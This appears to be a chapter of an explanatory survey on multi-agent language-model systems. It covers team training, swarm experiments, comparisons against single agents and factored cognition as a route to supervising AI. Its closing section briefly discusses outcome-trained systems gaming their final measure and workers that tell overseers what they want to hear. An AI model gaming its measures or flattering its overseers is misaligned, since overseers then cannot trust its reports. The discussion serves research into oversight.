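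The agents run at the same time, and a slow one doesn't hold up the rest. An agent with nothing to do can go idle until a message wakes it, and it uses no tokens while idle. The harness also gives the agents new random names in every attempt. Otherwise the policy might learn a convention such as sending everything to agent_1.

### Paying for the best outcome

The whole team receives one reward:

R = S · (1 − λ · min(1, tokens used / tokens allowed))

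S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the right answer and 0 if none does. The token counts cover the whole team, and λ is 0.25. A team that succeeds using half its token allowance gets a reward of 0.875, and one that succeeds using all of it gets 0.75. A failed team gets 0 however few tokens it used, because giving failed teams more reward for using fewer tokens would teach teams to give up early. Eight teams attempt each problem, and every token a team's members write gets that team's group-relative advantage, as in WideSeek-R1.

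The reward depends on the team's best outcome, not on the sum or average over its members. With a sum, four agents that all found the same answer would earn four times as much as a team in which one agent found it and told the others to stop. Larger teams would also earn more just for being larger. With an average, a team in which one of four agents is right would earn only a quarter of the reward, so agents would do best by each solving the whole problem and arguing toward a consensus instead of dividing the work.

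Rewarding a team for its best outcome has a drawback that Jha and colleagues don't discuss. A team gets the full reward even if one agent is right and three are confidently wrong, but a user who received four different answers would still have to work out which one to believe.

### Two tasks with opposite mathematics

In the first task, each agent receives a private number from 1 to 99, and the team has to return all the numbers in ascending order. Sorting is easy, so the difficulty is getting every number to at least one agent. Suppose that each transfer of a number to a given agent (sending it, reading it and recording it correctly) succeeds with probability q. That agent needs N − 1 transfers, so it ends up with everything with probability q^(N−1). The chance that at least one of the N agents does so is

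P ≤ min(1, N · q^(N−1))

With q = 0.7 and four agents, N · q^(N−1) is 4 × 0.343, or about 1.37, so the bound is 1 and rules nothing out. With sixteen agents, the bound is about 0.08. A larger team therefore needs more reliable communication to do as well as a smaller one.

The second task is a maze in which every junction has three doors leading deeper. After three levels there are 27 dead ends, one of which is the exit, and searching all of it takes up to 780 moves, usually more than one agent can afford. Any agent can find the exit without help. If each succeeds with probability p and they search independently, the team succeeds with probability

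P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Best-of-N runs N independent copies of an agent and counts a success if any copy succeeds. If each copy has a 30% chance of success, four copies give a 76% success rate and sixteen give 99.7%. Best-of-N is a demanding baseline for self-organising teams because it improves with every added agent and needs no communication.

### How the number task came to be organised

Jha and colleagues trained teams of four and tested them on 32 new problems, with six attempts at each. They also trained variants that lacked one part of the method.

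| Training | Number task (%) | Maze (%) |
|---|---|---|
| s³ | 93.2 | 89.6 |
| Each agent paid only for its own success | 12.5 | 90.6 |
| Imitation of the policy's own successful teams | 34.9 | not run |
| Team reward, no messages | not run | 70.3 |
| Agents trained alone, best of four | not run | 80.2 |

Before training, teams solved 1.6% of the number problems. In about half of the early teams, at least one agent never sent its number, and in most of the others the agents exchanged direct messages. In a few teams, every agent happened to broadcast its number exactly once. These teams succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than those that exchanged direct messages on the same problems. Training reinforced broadcasting once, and by the end about 80% of teams did it.

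This is good evidence that a team reward can produce an organisation nobody imposed. The model had seen no demonstrations, although its prompt did include a sample broadcast giving the number forty-two. (Across the trained versions, a quarter of the wrong numbers that agents sent were 42.)

When Jha and colleagues rewarded each agent only for its own list, more agents waited to read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many never sent anything. Late in training, silent agents gave the right answer 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent messages, but teams with a silent member did worse. The silence does not seem to have been deliberate free riding, since the silent agents' reasoning mentioned reward in only about 1% of turns. In nearly half of their turns they were planning to send their number, but often a teammate's message interrupted them and they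 turned to their inbox instead.

The trained habit carried over only partly to larger teams. Success fell to about 55% with eight agents and about 18% with twelve, and no version did well with sixteen. Jha and colleagues emphasise that the eight-agent teams solved over 25 times as many problems as the best alternative, but that alternative solved only about 2%. In teams of four, communication was no longer the main problem. In 71% of the late failures, an agent received every number but wrote one down wrong, which a larger model would probably do less often.

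### How the maze came to be organised

The maze results are weaker evidence for self-organisation. All agents see the doors in the same order, and copies of one policy tend to choose the same door. Teams trained without demonstrations made 99.9% of their first moves through the first door, and they solved only 13.5% of the mazes.

The successful teams began by imitating a script in which four explorers announced which branch they were taking and reported which branches they had finished. Imitation alone brought teams to 84.9%, and reinforcement learning added 4.7 points, though the agents kept the script's two kinds of message almost unchanged. For agents trained alone, the best-of-four score fell from 81.8% to 80.2% after reinforcement learning.

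Switching off messages lowered performance by 19 points, but that comparison overstates the benefit of communication because the teams without messages crowded through the first door. Agents trained alone spread almost evenly over the three doors by chance. Communicating teams beat those agents by 9.4 points, which is a better measure of the benefit. This lead was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, though a lead of 7.3 points with six agents was. With eight or more agents the lead disappeared, since independent search was already close to perfect.

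Agents rewarded only for their own success did as well here as agents given a team reward, because in a maze a teammate's report about an empty branch is useful to whoever reads it, and sending one takes little effort.

Jha and colleagues describe the agents' roles as emergent and complementary, but in the number task every agent ended up doing the same thing, and in the maze the agents' roles differed only in which branch each one searched. All four agents announced a branch before reading anything, so 40% of these first announcements duplicated a teammate's, where at least 25% had to because there were only three branches. Agents also trusted each other too easily. In about a third of the failed teams, an agent had read a false report that the branch with the exit was empty. Teams with such a report succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for the others.

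The models had 0.6 billion parameters in the number task and 1.7 billion in the maze, and each variant had only one training run. More importantly, Jha and colleagues did not test s³ against a team with an orchestrator. They compare it only in words with Avalon-M1, which trains a far larger model to act as a chief executive that hires up to eight specialists. Their results therefore show that a leaderless team can learn to cooperate, but not whether it does better than a team with a leader. Other groups can test this cheaply, at least on small models. The training example in Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a guide to teaching agents to communicate, costs about $50 to run.

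### Bidding for the next turn

Agents can also settle who does what by auction. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, trained three agents to gather materials and make an iron pickaxe in the game Minecraft. At each turn every agent bids between 0 and 1, and the highest bidder acts. The bid also decides how the agents share the credit. If b is the winning bid at turn t and r the reward the game pays at that turn, then

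vₜ = rₜ + bₜ₊₁ · vₜ₊₁

and the agent that acted keeps (1 − bₜ) · vₜ. Suppose the last agent won its turn with a bid of 0.8 and earned 10. It keeps 2 and passes 8 back to the agent before it. If that agent had bid 0.5 and earned nothing directly, it keeps 4 and passes on the other 4. An agent that badly wants to act thus has to give more of the proceeds to those who prepared the way.

On new Minecraft worlds, the bidding team earned an average reward of 41.5, compared with 20.3 for a single agent trained with the same amount of computation. When the same trained agents took turns instead of bidding, they earned 23.8. The auction replaces the orchestrator, but people had already designed the team by making one agent a logger, one a miner and one a smith, each with its own weights.

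### Teams without any training in teamwork

Strong models can gain from working in a leaderless team without being trained for it. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) put identical agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a shared workspace to play ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. Teams of five completed 8.0% of games, while the best of five independent agents completed 2.2%. Matching the team would have taken 33 independent agents and 4.9 times as many tokens. The gain came from four of the 25 games. All 64 agents that tried one of these four alone failed, while teams of five solved it 65% of the time.

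The same approach worked on a research problem, shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits. Four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human solution and 3,160 for the best independent agent.

These teams had no leader, but each agent had to claim a distinct approach before it started and could adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result. The second rule depends on agents being able to measure progress. On Terminal-Bench, where agents often can't tell which of two unfinished solutions is better, a pair that communicated did no better than two independent attempts. On ARC-AGI-3, independent agents were ahead at budgets below about 400,000 tokens per agent, because coordination takes effort before it brings any benefit.

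### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

By far the largest team with a published account worked in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that it can, by showing that a fluid starting at rest and driven by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. A computer has checked the proof.

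The agents ran on an unreleased model and worked in groups. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and send messages within their own group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on this problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, or one message per 48,000 tokens. Willison calculates that the roughly 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI tried that week would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. An OpenAI researcher's estimate, in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, is several million dollars.

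People made several decisions that shaped the search:

- They chose the problems and gave different versions to different groups. Some groups had to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.
- They encouraged the groups to try different approaches.
- When a team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, they moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution to build on.
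- They switched the agents to a further trained version of the model partway through.
- They used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group, and wrote new prompts based on them. The group that found the proof had received this guidance.

Mollick calls this coordination structure "remarkably thin" and says the swarm worked out the rest. The list is short for 10,000 agents and 88 hours. But people decided what everyone worked on and when to change course, and the ideas that crossed from one group to another went through Codex and a new prompt, so the run was centrally coordinated at that level. Quanta Magazine reports a dispute over credit with Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had announced related results hours earlier.

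OpenAI says that the model was still in training and that the agents were coordinating, but not whether the training taught them to coordinate. It doesn't describe how the 10,000 agents divided the work, so some of them may have directed others. It also reports no run in which the same number of agents worked without exchanging messages, so it's unclear how much the teamwork contributed. Much of the result may be due to the model itself, which OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

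## When dividing the work helps

OpenAI's account of its Navier–Stokes run doesn't separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of the amount of computation, and neither do most claims that teams of agents do better. A team uses more tokens than one agent, and a model that can use more tokens usually does better with or without a team. In its own testing, Anthropic found that multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks.

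### What to compare a team with

A fair test compares the team with three baselines. The first is a single agent with as many tokens as the whole team. The second is best-of-N, or a majority vote over independent attempts when nobody can check which attempt is right. The third is a single agent with good context management, because a single agent may fail only because its context fills up. Kimi K2.5's swarm lost most of its lead on BrowseComp once the single agent could discard old history. The s³ maze teams lost their lead over independent search once they had eight agents.

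In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) gives a rule for reading such comparisons. To show that working together helps, a team has to beat a baseline that used at least as many resources. Showing that it doesn't help requires a baseline that matches the team without using more resources.

Choi and colleagues (2025) compared single answers, debate and voting across 14 pairs of model and benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated for two rounds were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote over the agents' first answers, before any of them had read the others', was right 74.7% of the time. Debating therefore lowered accuracy by 3.2 points and took more computation than the vote.

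This vote was also a cheap baseline. A debate among K agents over T rounds uses as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1) · K(K − 1) · r

independent answers, where r is the share of an attempt's tokens that belong to the answer and not the prompt. With five agents, two rounds and r at one half, k is 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20, so a vote at equal cost would have had 20 answers to count instead of five. In the nine published studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited, 123 team results beat a single answer, and 53 of them no longer did against repeated sampling.

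### Why messages can lose information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why a team might do worse at equal budget. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that a team's agents write on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can leave out a clue but can't contain more about the answer than the material it summarises. An agent that made perfect use of its context would therefore do at least as well as any team working from messages.

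Real models use long contexts imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela point out that the guarantee then no longer holds. A team that filters the material well may beat a single agent that struggles to use all of it. The inequality also applies only to material that has already been collected. Subagents that search the web bring in new pages, though a single agent with the same budget could read those pages too, more slowly and with more text in its context.

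The experiment tested four models and five multi-agent designs on questions that require chaining several facts. With 500 tokens for thinking, the single agent averaged 39.0%, a debate 38.0% and a step-by-step pipeline 37.6%. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which is too little to reason with. An equal budget is hard to enforce, however. A single Gemini agent produced much less visible thinking than the limit allowed, while teams of Gemini agents produced more because they made several calls.

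### Gains and losses in 260 configurations

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much broader test on tasks that need tools. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements on six benchmarks, which came to 260 configurations after Anthropic retired one of the models. The arrangements were a single agent, three independent agents, an orchestrator with three subagents, three agents that debate, and a hybrid in which subagents report to an orchestrator and also talk to each other. They kept the tools and task prompts the same and did not train any model to delegate.

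The table gives the single agent's average score and the relative change with two of the teams.

| Benchmark | One agent | With an orchestrator | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysts' questions) | 34.9 | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2 | −3.1% | −14.9% |
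| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4 | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8 | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Debating agents did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Over all the benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

The traces show where the extremes come from. On a finance question, one subagent read news and regulatory reports, another read company filings, a third looked at the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent reading the same sources in turn covered less of them. In PlanCraft, a single agent asked to make a diorite wall looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the grid and crafted the wall. The team assigned one subagent to do the crafting, which was the only necessary job, and two others to research the recipe and check an inventory that every agent could already see.

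Kim and colleagues say that every arrangement had the same budget of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per attempt. But the orchestrated teams took 27.7 turns per task, against 7.2 for the single agent, and had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens at almost the same success rate, so they evidently used about three times as many tokens in total. This makes the losses more convincing, since the teams did worse despite using more tokens, but it weakens the evidence for the gain in finance, because a single agent with three times the tokens might have closed part of the gap.

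Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and orchestrated teams 4.4 times. They estimated these factors from the traces to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in wrong answers. The single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, orchestrated teams failed 53.7%, and independent agents failed 63.0%, about 1.2 times the single agent's rate.

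An orchestrator seems to catch some mistakes. With one, 8.3% of traces left out something the agents had already established, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. The independent agents had no such check, because the final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Their poor results are therefore weak evidence about best-of-N, which selects a successful attempt.

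### The 45% rule and later tests

Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. It comes from a regression in which the number of agents has a small positive effect (0.040) and a negative effect that grows with the single agent's score (0.236). The two cancel when that score is 0.040/0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above average, or about 45%.

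The evidence for the 45% threshold is weak. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 0.236 is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for all the results coming from just six benchmarks. The term that remains significant shows only that scores are higher on tasks where the single agent also scores higher. A low single-agent score also isn't enough for an orchestrator to help, since the single agent scored well below 45% on Terminal-Bench and an orchestrator still made results worse.

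Tests on newer models gave mixed support. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 rose from 45% alone to 48% in its best team, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, roughly as the rule would suggest. But the regression predicted that the hybrid would be the best arrangement for all three newer models, and it was not the best for any of them.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on customer service, with a simulated customer and a limit on how many tokens each system could write. The team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. It did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the two comparisons where the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. With no limit on tokens, the team at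 best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

This is strong evidence against that particular team, but the team had a serious flaw. Its orchestrator was never given the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. Using a different simulated customer also turned the tied comparison into a 10-point gain for the team. In code review, a more ordinary setting, *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) found that single agents did about as well as teams and sometimes better.

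### Spending more to finish sooner

For some users, time is the main constraint. In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had six hours to rebuild a large program without seeing its source code. On the five hardest programs in the ProgramBench benchmark, the average test pass rate was 19.3% with one agent, 20.7% with eight and 28.8% with 128. On the document converter pandoc, the rate rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. The agents claimed their own subtasks without an orchestrator.

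The extra agents used much more computation, so the result doesn't show that dividing the work helps when total computation is equal. Still, one agent can't do more than six hours of work in six hours, and someone with a deadline may be willing to use the extra computation. The returns fell steeply on pandoc, where the last 896 agents added about 4 points. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in smaller web applications, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, while total token use kept rising with team size.

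*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) found that teams beat a single agent on ProgramBench, but cost three to seven times as much and took longer in most configurations. Teams whose lead agent delegated only the planning did as well as those whose lead delegated planning, coding and testing, at half the cost.

"Planning" here largely meant running the original program to find out how it behaved. Many workers can do this at once without interfering with each other, and it doesn't require a strong model. A strong lead with cheap planners got 47.5% of the gain of an all-strong team for 13.9% of the added cost. With cheap coders, the team did worse than the strong agent working alone, and adding coders split the program into more files that the lead had to fit together. This pattern depends on the task. On a small benchmark that provides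 the program's layout in advance, delegating the coding helped most.

### Cursor's SQLite swarms

Cursor sells software for running swarms of coding agents, so it has an interest in showing that they work. Its *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes a July 2026 experiment in which swarms rebuilt the database program SQLite in the programming language Rust, using the 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. Cursor then scored the results on a large suite of database queries hidden from the agents.

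The swarm is organized as a tree. A planner at the root splits the goal into pieces and may hand a piece to another planner to split further. Workers at the ends of the branches write the code. Each agent either plans or writes code, never both. Lin suspects that swarms work mainly because this division of work keeps each agent's context small, and less because the agents work in parallel.

Lin compared an older version of the swarm with a new one, using four mixes of models. After four hours, the new swarms had passed between 73% and 85% of the tests and the old ones between 11% and 77%. All the new swarms eventually passed everything, at very different prices:

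| Planners | Workers | Cost of the new swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

Composer 2.5 is Cursor's cheap model, built on Kimi K2.5 according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Workers used most of the tokens in every run, and they cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 swarm and $411 in the swarm that Opus planned. A better planner did not always save money. Fable's planning cost slightly less than Opus's, but its workers used several times as many tokens.

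The old swarm failed mostly at coordination. With Grok 4.5, it saved 68,000 changes to the code in two hours, about 70 times the new swarm's pace, and ran into more than 70,000 conflicts between them. In one file, 1,173 agents caused 7,771 conflicts. Planners that had no information about each other built the same component in different ways, and the program ended up with three separate packages for the database language SQL. Lin calls this "split-brain design".

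Cursor made the agents in its new swarm record design decisions in shared documents. The code links to these documents, and the compiler checks the links. A neutral agent settles conflicting changes, and another agent splits up files that have grown too large. The Grok swarm then had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. In the mix led by Fable, the finished database engine had 9,908 lines of code, compared with 64,305 from the old swarm.

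The experiment shows that coordination can determine whether a swarm succeeds or fails, and that cheap workers can be good enough under a strong planner. It doesn't show that a swarm beats one agent, because every graded run used a swarm. Cursor also left out GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell into "runaway spirals" that the company didn't have time to fix by adjusting the prompts.

### Decisions that nobody wrote down

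Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had predicted this kind of trouble. In his 2025 post "Don't Build Multi-Agents", he wrote that having agents work together "only results in fragile systems". In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), he explains the problem using the example of building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One agent builds the background and another builds the bird. Each has to make choices that its brief does not mention, such as the drawing style or how fast things move. Neither can see what the other chose, so the two parts may not fit together even if each is fine on its own.

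Longer briefs help less than one might expect. harryfloyd notes in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* that giving both agents the full task also failed. The conflicting choices arise during the work, so nobody could have put them in the brief. Yan's first principle, as summarised in *Cognition / Devin*, was therefore that agents should share their full traces and not just messages. In practice this favours a single agent, since sharing every trace removes the small contexts that make delegation attractive.

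In April 2026, Cognition announced that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes. One agent reviews finished code in a fresh context, and ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale* reports that this agent finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, 58% of them severe. Devin can also consult a model from another company, or manage other Devins on tasks that last a week. ZenML adds that it is still hard to train models to delegate and communicate well.

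The revision keeps much of the original argument. One agent at a time changes the code while others give advice ("writes stay single-threaded", in the words of gu-log's *multi-agent*). Samway and colleagues' results support this, since their extra workers were most useful before anyone had written any code. Cursor's new swarm lets many agents write at once, but only with a system for recording the decisions that Yan said would clash.

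### Which tasks split well

Taken together, the evidence favours splitting a task when three conditions hold:

- **The parts are independent.** The finance questions had separate sources to read, while each step in PlanCraft depended on the one before.
- **The parts share little state.** Workers who probe a program leave it as it was. Workers who edit the same files undo each other's work, as Cursor's did.
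- **Each part is cheap to check.** An orchestrator can only catch a bad report if checking it takes less work than doing the job again.

The last condition, that work is easy to check, applies to the parts as well as the final answer. If only the final answer is easy to check, best-of-N benefits as much as a team. PlanCraft also shows that easy checking can't make up for missing the other two conditions, since you can see in the game whether the wall exists.

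Under these conditions, splitting a task adds little overhead, but it helps only when a single agent would run into a limit, usually its context or the time available. Better models can do more before reaching that limit, and a single Kimi K3 agent has already outscored the K2.6 swarm on BrowseComp.

The list of two hundred museums is a good task to divide. No founding date depends on another, a second look at a museum's website is enough to check one, and the subagents share only the format of the table. The one hidden decision is whether "founded" means the year of the charter or the year the doors opened. Ten subagents may decide this differently unless the orchestrator adds a sentence to its briefs specifying which to use. A single agent that saved finished rows to a file could probably do the same work with fewer tokens, so the main gain from dividing it would be time.

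Changing a customer's flight is a poor task to divide among subagents. What the agent should ask next depends on the customer's last reply, every action affects the same booking, and a mistake may come to light only after the agent has made the change. Yang and Shi's team of agents did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, and it often failed by running out of tokens or doing nothing. A separate subagent might still be useful for checking a proposed change against company policy before it goes through, since that requires only reading. Yang and Shi cite Kang and colleagues (2026), who found that such checkers raised the share of airline tasks an agent got right in all four attempts by 6 to 12 points, though the comparison did not equalize the amount of computation used.

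## Factored cognition: the hope that small steps would keep reasoning checkable

Factored cognition means solving a hard problem by splitting it into parts that are easy to check. The idea is older than trained orchestrators, and its early advocates in AI safety wanted it mainly for supervision. If every part is small enough for a person to understand, people might be able to supervise an AI system whose work as a whole is beyond them.

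### Fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants

Ought, a non-profit research lab, ran the main experiments on factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines it as breaking reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks" and introduces it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question about a field of physics you have never heard of. If you could hand out 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who each get 15 minutes of their own but return their answers immediately, you could answer much harder questions. If each copy also had 100 assistants, and so on down the tree, you could answer harder ones still.

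The factored cognition hypothesis is that a tree like this could do essentially any important thinking. The tasks have to be self-contained, so that a worker can do one without knowing the larger problem. Someone helping with a physics problem does not need to know that it is about physics. AOrchestra does not meet this requirement, because each of its subagents saw the user's original question.

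In a 2018 talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought described how people could work this way. Each person gets a workspace with one question and can write notes, ask sub-questions or reply. A different person answers each sub-question in a new workspace. Workers pass along long documents as pointers, which can be opened when needed. Since nobody spends more than about 15 minutes on a problem, workers don't build up private understanding and have to write down all the reasoning that matters.

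Stuhlmüller expected some problems to be hard to break into small steps, such as an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has spent weeks learning concepts, and a crowd of newcomers would need an explicit substitute for that learning. He also pointed out that factored cognition is a research question and doesn't make an AI system safe by itself. A developer would still need a way to train a model with it.

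### Iterated amplification

The best-known way is iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed for tasks that nobody can demonstrate or judge directly. Their example is designing a transit system, where the real results take years to arrive. The method builds a training signal out of easier questions:

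1. A person, H, takes a question and breaks it into sub-questions.
2. Copies of the current model, X, answer them.
3. H combines the answers into an answer to the original question. H and the copies together are called Amplify(X).
4. X learns to predict that answer directly from the question.
5. The cycle repeats with the improved X.

One of their tests shows how this builds up. A rule σ sends each of 64 items to another item, and the question is where an item ends up after the rule has acted k times. H can look up only a single application, but knows that

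σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

At first X answers at random, but H can work out two or three applications from the lookups alone. Once X has learned those, H can handle four to seven applications by asking X twice. The next round raises the limit to 15, and after five rounds X can handle up to 63. After n rounds, X approximates a tree of about 2ⁿ workers without anyone having to run that tree.

X learned this and four similar tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But "H" in these tests was a hand-written program. Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

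For the method to work, a person coordinating several copies of X must do better than one copy. The team can be slow and wasteful, since even a 10% improvement gives X something to learn from. A commercial swarm faces a much stricter requirement because it has to justify its cost on every task.

### The premises of the safety argument

The argument that such a system would be safe as well as capable has four premises:

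1. People can split any important task into small pieces that need little context.
2. A person, or a model standing in for one, can check each piece.
3. Each worker is aligned, in the sense that all its effort goes into the question it received.
4. Combining aligned workers preserves alignment, and so does training a model to imitate the combination.

If all four hold, any bad outcome would have to result from a chain of steps that people had endorsed. Stuhlmüller called this "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour but a much better starting point than training a system only for success.

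The meaning of "aligned" in the third premise is disputed. A commenter on *Solving math problems by relay*, an account of one of Ought's experiments, argues that a worker only needs to be cheap and honest. He compares the system to a bureaucracy, where an outsider can see what is going on by following the official flow of information, as long as everyone is just doing their job. He adds that training doesn't produce this behavior by default, because staff learn to tell the boss what the boss wants to hear.

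The fourth premise needs a further safeguard when X learns to imitate the team, since X might also learn something else. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person, assisted by the model, inspects the model whenever training changes it.

### Ten minutes per programmer

Ought tested the first premise on people, without machine learning. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on mathematical programming puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each programmer had ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had not seen the problem. A typical puzzle would have taken one programmer 20 to 90 minutes alone.

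The players solved four of the 40 puzzles they started, but the low success rate may partly reflect limited effort. The 48 hours of work average only 72 minutes per puzzle, and 15 puzzles never had more than five players. Goldhaber and Evans, who wrote up the experiment, conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone.

The individual runs are more informative than the total. One player recalls opening ten-page documents of earlier attempts and using all ten minutes to read them. That player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because a one-line bug was still in the code at the end. Finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the code, and no player had time to understand both.

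The relay was only a partial test of the hypothesis, because the players worked one after another and all saw the whole puzzle. Ought's next published experiment was closer to a full test.

### One step of an argument at a time

Ought (2020) asked whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, using either short quotations or subclaims backed by quotations. A second expert read the review and added quotations against each step.

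Judges saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others judged whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. At least four people judged each step. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
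| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a case with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting everything would have given about 51% accuracy, so the arguments helped, but Ought could not tell whether adding subclaims helped further. Ought chose the pass mark and the way of combining judgments after seeing the data, so these are the most favorable figures available. With a pass mark of 75% and the median judgment, accuracy on the cases with subclaims fell to 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method "brittle" even for arguments of one to five steps.

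One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The activists were adults, and one was a college graduate, but the supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", which looked like good evidence without the rest of the review. The hints about their age were scattered across the review, and no short quotation could counter the misleading ones. In another case, every subclaim about a reviewer's attitude to a banned film looked relevant, and the judges missed that none showed the reviewer was glad about the spread of its political message in particular.

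Both failures are relevant to the premise that people can check each piece. A piece may look correct because the information that would reveal its error is elsewhere, and pieces that each look sound may not together support the conclusion.

Ought planned experiments with larger trees and longer texts. In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), Wei Dai called the results not very conclusive and asked whether there had been any more since, as he could find none. Ought later built Elicit, a research assistant for reviewing scientific literature, on the principle of supervising how a system reasons.

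### Supervising the process or the outcome

Ought (2022) explains that principle by contrasting two ways of training. Under process supervision, people understand the decomposition a system follows and give feedback on the individual steps. Under outcome supervision, training adjusts the whole system according to the final result. The James Webb Space Telescope is an example of trust in a process. Engineers trusted it to unfold in space because they understood the plan and the parts, without having watched a hundred similar telescopes succeed.

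For the museum list, outcome supervision would compare the finished table with the correct dates. Process supervision would check whether twenty museums per subagent is a sensible split, whether the brief makes clear what "founded" means, and whether each date comes from a page that supports it.

Ought preferred supervising a system's process rather than its outcomes because this can work where outcomes arrive too late to learn from, as in forecasts over decades, and because it gives the system less incentive to game the final measure. Ought worried that training on outcomes erodes the meaning of a system's parts. Its example is MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi. One of MuZero's networks looks like a model of how the game works, but the networks were trained only to be useful together, so that network need not represent anything a person would recognise.

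A system may do its own decomposition under process supervision. "Task decomposition is another subtask, after all," as Ought puts it. A model that plans its own work therefore doesn't conflict with factored cognition, provided somebody supervises how it plans. The training of Kimi K2.5's swarm leaves that part out:

| | Iterated amplification | Kimi K2.5's swarm training |
|---|---|---|
| Who splits the task | A person, or a model imitating one | The orchestrator |
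| What the splitter learns from | Examples of how a person splits questions | The score of the final result |
| What makes an answer good | The person's judgement in combining the parts | A fixed rule or a judge model |
| After training | One model answers directly | The orchestrator keeps splitting tasks |

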